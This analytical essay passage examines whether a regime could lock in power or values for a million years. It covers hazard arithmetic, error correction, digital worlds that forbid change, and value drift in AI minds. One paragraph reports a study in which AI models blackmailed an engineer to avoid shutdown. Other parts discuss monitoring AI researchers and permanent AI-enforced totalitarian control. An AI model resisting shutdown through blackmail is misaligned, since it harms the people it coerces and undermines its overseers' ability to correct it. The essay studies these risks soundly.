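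The Catholic Church has kept its bishops, its sacraments and a creed from the fourth century, and its popes claim an unbroken succession from Saint Peter. Its teaching on practical matters has changed much more. The medieval Church forbade lending at interest, which it now accepts. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the view that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion reason leads them to, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom. The Church has also preserved itself better than its control over others, since it lost much of Europe to Protestantism.

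A few empires would probably last a very long time even if nothing special protected them. If empires faced a constant risk of ending that gave them an average life of 298 years, about six out of 168 would last more than a thousand years by luck alone, and at least five of Ciliberti's did.

### The arithmetic of a constant risk

Suppose a regime faces the same risk of ending, *h*, every year. Its chance of surviving for *T* years is then e^(−*hT*). Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is about 0.693 divided by *h*. An annual risk of 0.5% gives a half-life of 139 years. A half-life of a million years would require an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million, roughly 7,000 times lower.

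| Annual risk of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.34% (average for Ciliberti's empires) | 207 years | 3.5% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | practically zero |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

A regime with a 0.01% chance of collapsing each year would be more secure than any government in history, but would still have no realistic chance of lasting a million years. Caplan gives an unageing Stalin an 80% chance of ruling for another 65 years or so, which implies an annual risk of about 0.34%, the same as for an average empire. At that rate, Stalin would have only about a 3% chance of ruling for another thousand years.

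When a regime faces several independent dangers, their annual risks add up. If five dangers each contribute 0.1% a year, removing four of them raises the regime's half-life only from 139 to 693 years. Removing 99.9% of the original risk would raise it to 139,000 years. To last a million years, a regime would have to almost eliminate every danger, including any that never had time to matter in a state that lasted three centuries. These figures assume a constant risk, and a regime whose risk kept falling could last much longer.

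### How much does past failure prove?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't regard past instability as strong evidence about the future, because technology could remove its causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems would not age. Once people had invented every major technology, there would be no new ones to upset the social order. Loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials who have often changed sides. Nobody has yet ruled the world, but they point out that world government has been technically possible only for a short time.

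In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) doubts that technology will have this effect. He notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest, and criticises him for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting institutions. Writing, for instance, preserved old ideas but also led to an enormous variety of new ones. Schliesser also finds it utopian to suppose that most of the world's powers would agree to set up a permanent institution. This is a fair objection to a forecast that they will, but Finnveden et al. mostly argue that such an institution is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

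The defeat of the Third Reich is weak evidence about how long a regime with no foreign enemies would last, just as eighteenth-century records are a poor guide to the risk of dying from smallpox now that vaccination has eradicated it. But people who would once have died of smallpox now live long enough to die of cancer or heart disease. A regime that escaped invasion and succession struggles might likewise last long enough to meet problems that no earlier state survived to face.

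We therefore can't tell from history whether a million-year regime is possible. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the annual risk of collapse was below 7 in 10 million, we would need more than four million years of government without a collapse. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, and almost all of them ended. The case for permanence has to rest on how a future regime would work, and on whether its designers could reduce each of these risks almost to zero.

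## How could a digital world be programmed to forbid change?

Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and heirs, any of whom might change their minds. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky imagines a regime that depends on a computer program instead. Its ruler reprograms the virtual environment where a community of digital people lives so that nobody can ever take away the ruler's power. Such an environment need not wear out or run short of anything, so everything in it could physically stay the same for as long as the server kept running.

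### Karnofsky's scenario

The scenario begins when a community of digital people forms its own government, either by overpowering the existing one or by getting its consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals the laws that protect digital people's basic rights. Its head wants to keep himself or herself, or a favoured ideology, in power forever. Everyone in the community, including the head, lives inside the same program, so the head has the program changed, either by getting access to the source code or by using robots to alter the server physically. Certain facts about the world, such as who is in power, can then never change. If an action would change one of them, the environment blocks it or resets itself to an earlier state.

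Blocking and resetting would feel different to the people inside. Suppose some officers plan to arrest the ruler. If the environment blocks them, they reach the palace and find the doors will not open. If it resets, everyone goes back to the week before the officers met, and nobody remembers the plot.

Whoever programs a virtual world can make some crimes impossible, whereas a physical government can only punish most crimes after they happen. In Karnofsky's example, the environment could prevent violence by never sending anyone the signals that correspond to being punched or shot. He adds that a wise civilisation could use the same methods to guarantee basic rights or to prevent any dictator from ever gaining power.

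He concedes that people outside could still destroy the server, hack it or alter it. But he says that if all this happened after a long period of space colonisation, the server might be light-years from anyone who would want to. This answer is reasonable for a remote colony but weak for a server on Earth. Distance also does not protect the server from the machines that maintain it. Any server needs power and spare parts, and a robot that can replace a processor can probably replace the program as well. The ruler may have used such a robot to take control. The repair robots work in the physical world, where the environment's code does not limit what they can do, so the regime would need some other way to control them.

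The ruler would also have to decide whether to keep a password that can alter the code. Anyone who stole the password, or talked the ruler into using it, could end the regime. If the ruler destroyed it, nobody, including the ruler, could change the code, even to correct a mistake.

Karnofsky later called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and referred readers to the physicist Jess Riedel's informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Riedel argues there that if AGI with stable goals is possible, it will be technologically feasible for such a system to fix those goals permanently. Karnofsky drew on the notes for the idea that error correction could make a digital society extremely stable. Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman later set out the argument more fully in *AGI and Lock-in*.

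### How error correction works

Computers store information as bits, each 0 or 1, and a cosmic ray or a worn part can occasionally flip one. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that if a stored bit has a chance ε of flipping at each step and nobody repairs it, its chance of being right after *s* steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. With one chance in a million of flipping each day, the bit has only a 57% chance of being right after 2,700 years. Eventually the chance approaches 50%, and reading the bit is no better than tossing a coin. A regime therefore could not preserve its constitution forever by writing it on a disk and leaving it in a vault. Stored information decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gács 1986).

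The simplest kind of maintenance is majority voting. The computer keeps three copies of each bit and compares them regularly. If one copy differs from the other two, the computer overwrites it to match them. This fails only if two copies flip between comparisons, because the computer then overwrites the correct third copy. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in that time, the chance that at least two do is about three in a trillion.

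Whole extra copies take up a lot of space. Engineers can use much less with codes in which each check bit depends on many bits of the message. The noisy-channel theorem, which Claude Shannon proved in 1948, shows that for a sufficiently long message, some code makes the chance of error as small as one likes while lengthening the message by only a constant factor. If 1% of bits flip at random, about 9% of extra length is enough in principle, whereas storing three copies would take 200% extra and still leave about three bits in 10,000 wrong. The theorem does not provide a way to find such codes, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the best modern ones come close to the theorem's limit.

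A regime also has to run programs, and the theorem doesn't extend easily from storing information to computing with it. According to *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011), Peter Elias looked for a similar result for simple operations on pairs of bits and found that none existed under his assumptions. The usual remedy is to break a computation into steps, run each step several times on different hardware, and pass the most common answer to the next step.

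But the part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine can't be more reliable than the component that produces its final answer. He got round this by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, further components bring the bundle closer to having all or none of its wires carry a signal, so small errors don't build up. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, an operation goes wrong about 3% of the time if the bundles have 1,000 wires, and about three times in ten billion if they have 10,000. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) later showed that a computer made entirely of unreliable parts could also work reliably on information held in its memory.

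Von Neumann thought his method was impractical with the technology of his day. By his calculation, a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 times as many parts to run for eight hours between errors. However, the number of copies needed for each step grows very slowly as computations get longer. If a computation has *w* steps and its designers accept a 1% chance of any error, each step can fail with a probability of at most about 0.01/*w*. Since every added copy cuts the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, the number of copies per step grows in proportion to log *w*, and the total number of operations grows in proportion to *w* log *w*. A computation of a trillion trillion steps needs less than twice as many copies per step as a computation of a trillion steps.

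*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) credits von Neumann with the original argument for this logarithmic overhead, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous. Finnveden and his co-authors also cite a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger.

All of this works only if the components are reliable enough. Voting among three copies stops helping once the voting component itself fails one time in six. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives a more general limit proved by Evans and Schulman. For components with three inputs, reliable computation is impossible at failure rates above about 21%. Failure rates in modern computers are far below both limits.

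### A billion years of daily repairs

Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day, that the copies flip independently, and that a computer repairs them by majority vote every day for a billion years, or about 365 billion days. With five copies, a bit is lost only if at least three flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the daily chance is about 10 × (10^−6)^3, or 10^−17. Over the full period, this gives about 3.7 expected failures for every million bits. The table also shows the result for a digital mind, assuming it takes up 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes.

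| Copies of each bit | Expected failures per bit in a billion years | Expected failures in a mind of 10^15 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365,000 | 4 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 10^15 |
| 5 | 0.0000037 | 3.7 billion |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^−11 | 13,000 |
| 9 | 4.6 × 10^−17 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 1.7 × 10^−22 | 0.0000002 |

With three copies, a typical bit would fail about once, so the mind would be lost. With eleven copies, the chance that any bit would be wrong at the end is only about one in six million.

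Real memory is far more reliable than this. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) would need to survive for a billion years. Finnveden used a failure rate of about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, some 65,000 times lower than the rate in the table, and found that five copies would give the whole petabyte a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

Finnveden then allowed for larger accidents, such as an earthquake that shatters a hard drive. Suppose the regime keeps its data at five sites, each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing everything, and the regime replaces any lost data within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at every moment for a billion years is then 99.96%. With five copies of each bit at each site, the regime would need 25 times the original storage. Storing everything a civilisation ever recorded this way would be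 expensive, especially if the civilisation had competitors, but Finnveden pointed out that a regime could reserve the method for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

### Faults that reach every copy

These calculations multiply small probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If the example also included a shared fault, with a one-in-a-trillion chance each day of hitting every copy at once, the chance of at least one such fault over a billion years would be about 31%. That chance would be the same with three copies, eleven or a million.

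A shared fault that happens on average once in 2.7 billion years would be too rare for engineers to measure by waiting for it, but with eleven copies it would account for almost all the risk. The same problem affects Finnveden's five sites. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five on the same day is one in a thousand trillion. A shared fault with a daily chance of one in a trillion would be a thousand times more likely.

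To keep the risk over a billion years below 1%, the regime would have to make shared faults rarer than one in 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe. A million years is a much easier target, since a daily chance of one in a trillion would then carry a risk of only 0.04%. But a daily chance of one in a billion would raise that risk to 31%. Even that daily chance is extremely small, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that the combined chance of all possible shared faults was lower.

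Von Neumann knew that treating faults as independent was a simplification. He described the assumption that faults depend on one another as "a good deal more realistic", then set it aside to make the problem manageable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume independence only for small hardware errors. They note that a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits together, and no error-correcting code within that computer can save them. They therefore want copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the information.

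Spreading copies across distant sites protects them well against meteors, but less well against bad instructions. Sites that repair one another have to communicate, and a link that can carry the command "replace your copy with this one" can also carry a mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in thousands of buildings around the world. A careful regime could update one site at a time and wait to see what happened, but this would catch only faults that appeared within the waiting period.

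### Flaws in the original code

Error correction preserves whatever the programmers wrote, including their mistakes. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a main guidance unit and a backup, both running the same software from the older Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed faster, and a number in the software grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed for it. Both units shut down almost simultaneously, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Neither had malfunctioned. They had correctly run the same program on the same figures, so any additional units running it would have shut down too.

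Some flaws could take centuries to appear. Programs commonly keep time by counting nanoseconds in a 64-bit number, which runs out after 292 years. Engineers could test such a program for a century without seeing anything wrong, and every copy would later fail at the same moment.

A flaw might also give the inhabitants of a virtual world a way out. In 2015 a researcher found a bug in widely used software for running virtual machines, which are computers simulated inside other computers. The bug was in the code for a simulated floppy-disk drive and had been there since 2004. It could let a program inside a virtual machine take control of the real computer underneath. Digital people would have far longer to search for such a bug, and some might have a strong motive to find one.

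One possible remedy is to have separate teams write the same program, so that they make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than independent faults would produce, apparently because the programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Using separate versions still helps, but much less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest.

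Mathematical proof is a better remedy for bugs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A regime with plenty of time could presumably do the same for its whole environment and so rule out very large classes of bugs. But such a proof only checks the code against a specification, so it can't show that the specification matches what the rulers intended.

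This gap is one reason to distrust sweeping appeals to error correction. In a discussion of the EA Forum essay *The control problem*, one participant suggested that an AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to stay practically uncorrupted "until heat death", when the universe runs out of usable energy. Another objected that this attributed "a magical quality" to error correction by applying it across different levels of a system. The objection holds against the claim that codes for bits will also preserve a system's aims, but not against the narrower claim that the bits themselves can last, which the mathematics supports well.

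A ban on changing the code would also prevent the rulers from fixing any mistakes they had made in it. They could allow amendments only for repairs, but somebody would then have to decide whether each proposed amendment was a repair, and people plotting to replace the rulers would describe their amendment as one.

### What counts as a forbidden change?

Karnofsky's environment has to detect that "who's in power" is about to change. A program can compare two files exactly or check an order's digital signature, but whether someone is in power is much vaguer. From 1603 to 1868, Japan's emperors kept their throne while the military government of the Tokugawa shoguns held most of the real power. A program that checked only who was emperor would have detected no change when the first Tokugawa shogun took over. In a digital regime, an adviser who chose what the ruler read might gradually become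 the real ruler without any official record changing.

Even the ruler's identity is hard to define. A digital ruler's mind is a file, but the file changes whenever the ruler learns or remembers anything, so a program that required an exact match would reject the ruler almost at once. If the program allowed small changes from one day to the next, they could eventually add up to a completely different person. It could instead compare the ruler with the original file, but someone would have to decide in advance how much the ruler could change in a million years and still count as the same ruler. Someone would also have to decide which copy would rule if there were two.

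A ruler might do better to lock in control of the computer. The environment could require a secret key for any command to pause or delete a person or to allocate processing time. This rule is precise enough for a program to enforce, and if everyone ran on the same server, it would give the key's holder enormous power. But it would lock in the power of whoever held the key more securely than that of any particular person, because a thief or a persuasive adviser who obtained the key could use it as well as the ruler could.

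Rules about behaviour are easiest to enforce when they forbid something definite. A program can stop a forbidden action when someone attempts it, but it can't enforce a rule that something must happen eventually, such as "there will be another election", because there is never a moment when people have definitely broken the rule. Setting a deadline solves this, so a program could require an election every five years and count the votes accurately. But the count wouldn't show whether the voters had heard both sides or were afraid of their employers.

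The regime also cannot always tell in advance what its citizens will do. Mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a certain thing. Engineers can often avoid this problem by using only programs simple enough to analyse, but digital people would be extremely complicated programs. The environment would therefore mostly have to monitor what they did and intervene in time.

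Values are harder still to specify. A program can keep the text of a creed identical for a billion years, but people can still reinterpret it, as they did the Confucian classics. A program that looked for forbidden words would miss a heresy that avoided them and might punish a loyal historian who quoted one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing an institution's goals in whole minds, which could judge unforeseen cases. Such minds would be a much richer record than a list of rules, but the regime would then depend on whether they kept their own values.

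The same paper says that error correction ensures only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't prevent changes that result from correctly processing new information. Suppose the army's robots obey whoever a majority of nine judges recognises as president. If five judges become convinced that the president has died and an impostor has taken over, the robots will correctly start to obey somebody else. Running the program on eleven computers wouldn't prevent this, because all eleven would produce the same answer. The designers could freeze the president's name in the code, but then the robots would have nobody to obey if the president really died.

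### What would a reset erase?

Karnofsky mentions that the environment could reset entirely to an earlier state or restore only certain key properties. A complete reset works even if the cause of the forbidden change is unknown, because it undoes everything that happened after the earlier state. But it also erases every discovery made, friendship formed and child born in that time. If the environment had to reset every fifty years or so, its people could never build on more than about fifty years of research.

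Resetting a digital world to an earlier state might not prevent a forbidden change from happening again. If the world contains no randomness and receives no new information from outside, it will run exactly as before, reach the same change and be reset again, repeating the same years for as long as the server lasts. Some random variation would break the loop. But if the causes of a rebellion were already present in the earlier state, most of the new histories might end in rebellion too.

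Resetting a digital world would not reset the world outside it. After twenty resets, the inhabitants might believe the regime was fifty years old when their server was a thousand years old and some of its parts were failing. Formation Research notes that restarting an AI ruler would return its goals to an earlier configuration that no longer fitted the world, and suggests forced restarts as a way to end a lock-in. A regime that relied on resets would need at least a maintenance system that kept its memory, and some other way to protect that system from change.

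The age of the backup matters too. Restoring the previous day's backup might bring back a change that had begun unnoticed a year before, and the error correction would then protect that change as reliably as it had protected the original. Going back to the first day of the regime would avoid this, but it would erase everything since.

A partial reset would be much less wasteful if it restored the constitution, the ruler and everyone's political opinions but kept research results. But the research itself can cause the change. Suppose historians discover that the founder forged the vote that brought the regime to power, and their book causes a revolt. If the environment restores people's minds but keeps the book, they can read it again. If it deletes the book, it also has to find every other work that depends on the evidence, perhaps including a statistics paper that used the forged vote as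 an example.

People who knew about the resets could also exploit whatever survived them. A dissident physicist might hide a message to her restored self in the last digits of a table of measurements. The regime could make hidden messages much harder to send by keeping only results that it had checked and rewritten in a standard form. It would still have to decide, for each result, whether knowing it might lead people to want a different government.

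## Would the minds running such a regime keep their values?

A regime could store its founders' goals perfectly and still end up pursuing something else, because the minds that carry out those goals have to learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that this is a gap in the argument from error correction. An AI governor might run a province for three hundred years without a hardware fault, but what it learned about floods, feuds and tax evasion in that time might change its goals for the province.

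### Why learning might change a mind's aims

Value drift would be a much smaller problem if an AI system kept its goals in a separate file. Engineers could store many copies of the file and let the rest of the system learn freely. Finnveden has said that most of the discussion of drift in *AGI and Lock-in* would then be unnecessary. But human minds don't seem to work like this. Our values appear to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which we also use to understand the world. If AGI is similar, new experience might occasionally shift its values along with its beliefs.

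A tax inspector, for example, might start out wanting everyone to pay a fair share. Over thirty years she gets very good at spotting false receipts, mostly by assuming every receipt is false until she can show otherwise. By the time she retires, she may care more about catching people than about fairness. Everything she learned was true and useful, and there was no single day when she changed her mind.

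Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four common causes of change in people's goals: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suspect that people change in these ways because it helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. An AI system need not get hungry, grow old or respond to social pressure, and developers who understood how training forms goals could try to leave such influences out. The AI systems running the regime would still have to take in new information, because if they learned nothing they could govern only a world that hardly changed.

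Developers do not yet have that much control. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training an older version on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas worked at least as well with far less data, and they also improved its behaviour in a broader audit. Training on documents and stories about good conduct helped too, and the improvement survived a later round of training, which is some evidence that values can last while a model learns. But values can also depend on details that developers might overlook. Li, Wichers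 and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values if they had earlier read different descriptions of how they should behave. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the same model can show strikingly different values when it carries out tasks than when it answers multiple-choice questions. Changes may also be getting harder to notice, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

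### When the concepts in a goal break down

Even a goal in a separate file has to refer to things, such as citizens or temples. If a mind's understanding of those things changes, the goal's meaning can change or become indefinite while the file stays the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what its world contains and how it works. If programmers define the agent's goal in terms of one model and the agent adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

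One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. So although the agent understands the world better, it no longer knows exactly what it is supposed to do.

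De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

To translate the goal, de Blanc matches places by how they behave and ignores their labels. He looks for the matching that makes it easiest to use each model to predict the other, both in what the agent would see and in where each step would take it. A computer search gave this result:

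| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end matches the old one, so the agent should go there, as most people would expect.

A small change to the goal makes the case much harder. If the programmers had told the agent to stand at place 3, they could have meant two steps from the left end or one step from the right end. These are the same place in a corridor of four places, but different places in a corridor of five. On de Blanc's matching, place 4 fully achieves the goal and place 3 has only about half the value, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. A programmer who had counted from the left would think it had gone to the wrong place. The original instruction doesn't specify which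 place is right, because nobody had any reason to be more precise while they believed there were four places.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of simple models, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. Defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives could avoid the crisis, since its possible perceptions don't change when its theories do. He finds this unsatisfactory because we usually care about the world itself, and the agent might tamper with whatever produces its perceptions. An agent that only wanted a thermometer to read 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

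### Shulman's teams of loyal copies

A regime might avoid much of this trouble by never letting its officials learn for long. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government could do this with emulations. The government would save an emulation while it was loyal, test copies of it thoroughly, and then make as many more as it needed. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved mind replaced it, so it would have little time to form new opinions. Billions of copies could serve in the army, the police and the civil service, perhaps enough to assign one to watch each of the other residents.

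The regime would delete the old copies, and they would have to accept this. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks some people's views about survival would make them suitable members. Someone who cares only about psychological similarity might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, because they could save a copy of a worker at its most alert and use a fresh copy for every short job.

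Shulman mentions that the method could be used to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Two governments that distrusted each other could also form joint teams of inspectors from their own loyal copies. If they regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, neither would need to fear that the other's inspectors would remember its secrets and use them in an attack.

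In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) replied that shared values would be much harder to maintain. He doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

Frequent replacement would prevent this, but the regime would lose much of what the copies had learned. If one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent plumber, it may be hard to combine their skills in a single saved mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson therefore expects a regime that relied on short-lived copies of one mind to innovate much less.

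He adds that evolution has already made people fairly well suited to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce some other ability, such as mental agility. Values are also usually less uniform across a nation than within a firm. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of cooperation with less sacrifice, and he sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch". But he accepts that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

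Hanson's reply is strong against the claim that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else. It is weaker when applied to a government that has no competitors and can get by with mediocre surgeons. His doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind applies in both cases, though. Shulman and his later co-authors prefer newly designed AI to emulations, partly because human minds drift in unnecessary ways. They also note that copies of a person could come into conflict, because each might want its own happiness.

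### How an institution could limit drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe ways an institution could keep its goals even if some of the minds running it drifted from them, mostly by giving less power to minds that have learned a lot since they were last checked.

An institution could keep its original minds in storage and wake fresh copies of them for important decisions. This prevents the gradual drift in values that comes from long experience. But a copy woken after ten thousand years would know nothing about the world it had to judge, and it might need years of lessons before it could understand a dispute over water rights on Mars. Those lessons could change its values, and whoever chose the lessons could influence its decision. One proposal is therefore to wake several copies, teach them in different ways and let some of them advise on how to teach the others.

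Another option is to ask many minds with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. This works well against random drift. If eleven minds each have an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority will have drifted only about three times in 10,000. Running eleven minds costs more than running one, but a rich regime could easily afford it for its most important decisions.

Voting does not protect values if the same influence reaches every voter. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation that wants to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new method that would supposedly produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a widespread flaw in the civilisation's reasoning. A large majority might then vote for the new method and start producing something other than happiness.

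Some jobs, such as scientific research, require a mind to learn for a long time. The institution could have less experienced copies supervise that mind and approve each new design before anyone used it. The supervisors would look mainly at results, so they might never meet an argument that had corrupted the researcher. This guards against drift from long study or from one dangerous idea, as long as the drift leads the researcher to propose something visibly wrong. Supervisors who didn't fully understand the work would have to reject some good designs, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect them to prevent catastrophes even if they misjudge some actions. If supervisors could read minds, they might also see that a researcher's goals had changed without learning why.

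To stop thousands of supervisors from developing their own interpretations, the institution could have one central group do the interpreting. It would then test everyone else mainly on whether they wanted to follow that group, and an official who met an unfamiliar case could ask the group for a ruling. Rulings would be slow over long distances, since a colony 100 light years away would wait at least 200 years for an answer. The arrangement would also be dangerous if the central group drifted, because loyal officials would follow it.

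Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if the institution used them on human minds, and perhaps on AI systems. A regime that woke, tested and deleted billions of minds might cause enormous suffering, though unscrupulous rulers might not care.

### Drift, or a proper response to new facts?

An institution can correct drift only if someone recognises it. Founders who lived before anyone could run a human mind on a computer, for example, might have built an AI judge to preserve their values, above all that the state should never kill anyone. Four thousand years later, most citizens are digital people and electricity is scarce. The government proposes to stop running a million of them against their will. It will keep their files safe and restart them when there is enough power, perhaps in a few centuries. The judge approves because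 it thinks that nobody will die.

The judge may have learned something the founders didn't know, that a stored person can wake up unharmed. Or, after thousands of years of deciding cases, it may have stopped caring much about people who aren't running. Its verdict is the same either way. The founders' instructions don't settle the question, because in their world killing people both stopped their experiences and ended their lives for good. The founders never had to say which of these they objected to, just as the programmers never had to say which end of the corridor they were counting from.

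Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several signs of drift. The clearest is that a mind wants something any sensible person would recognise as contrary to the original values. If the judge had ordered a massacre, that would be enough to show that its values had drifted. But sensible people could disagree about whether indefinite storage is a kind of killing.

An institution could also give a less informed copy an accurate summary of the judge's decision and ask whether the judge had broken a rule that the copy never wanted broken. The answer might depend on how the summary was worded, even if every version was accurate. The copy might approve if it heard that a million people would sleep until there was enough power, but be horrified if it heard that the state would switch off a million people who had begged it not to.

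The less informed copy might also be wrong. A surgeon from 1700 would probably be appalled to hear that surgeons today sometimes stop a patient's heart for an hour, at least until someone explained that a machine keeps the blood moving. An institution that always sided with the less informed mind would have forbidden these operations.

The last sign is that a verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which a mind hears the arguments. To test for this, the institution could tell half of its fresh copies first about people who woke up happily after centuries in storage, and the other half first about people whom earlier governments promised to restart and never did. If the two groups reached different verdicts after hearing everything, the institution would know that it had a problem but not which group to follow. The founders' values might not settle the question.

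In such cases, the three suggest choosing an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. Here the government could run everyone at a slower speed until the shortage ended. This seems sensible, but sometimes every option will look catastrophic to somebody with a reasonable claim to understand the founders.

### Can a regime stop philosophy without stopping technology?

An institution could avoid such questions to preserve its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could use weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep other minds away from them, or stop philosophical research altogether. This would protect it from arguments that would otherwise persuade every copy at once. Even incoherent values could last if nobody examined them closely. But the institution would also be much less likely to discover that its founders had made a terrible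 mistake.

The reader who proposed the happiness example doubted that anyone could build a filter to block all reasoning that might exploit a hidden flaw. Finnveden replied that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. The reader then asked whether one could really separate work on technology from philosophy, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

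This objection is right about some technologies. Engineers can improve a battery without asking what a person is, but a government can't sensibly introduce a way to merge two people into one without deciding whether the result has one vote or two. A regime could ban the merging of minds and still allow research on batteries. But it would have to predict which inventions would raise difficult questions, including some that looked harmless. For example, a scanner designed to find faults in AI workers might reveal that they were suffering.

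The reader also thought that the harm done by lock-in mattered more than whether it was technically feasible. If the only way to achieve it destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would be the more important fact. This is a good reason not to build such a regime, but it might not deter rulers who cared mostly about staying in power.

Complete stasis would go further still, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would largely remove the danger of drift through learning.

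### Would minds that kept thinking end up agreeing?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all institutions that took philosophy far enough might behave in very similar ways, even if they started with very different values. This might happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, and if careful thinkers tend to discover these truths and act on them.

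Two regimes with opposite aims might also adopt roughly the same compromise because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a large enough universe, there may be distant agents who reason much as we do. If we decide to cooperate, that is evidence that they will too, even though we can never communicate with them. An agent who accepts this argument has a reason to give some weight to the values of those distant agents.

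If either idea is right, a theocracy and a secular republic that both kept thinking might become hard to tell apart. The three accept that the claim that founders could preserve almost any values would then apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some questions. The other institutions could still be stable and might keep the shared view for as long as they lasted, but their founders' choice of values would have made little difference in the end.

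The existence of moral truths would not guarantee that these minds followed them, because a mind might understand that cruelty is wrong and still not care. Finnveden's best guess is that competent civilisations that tried to get things right would probably succeed, at least on questions with a well-defined answer. He is more pessimistic about civilisations strongly attached to their current views, which would probably include a regime designed to preserve its founders' values.

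### How confident are the authors?

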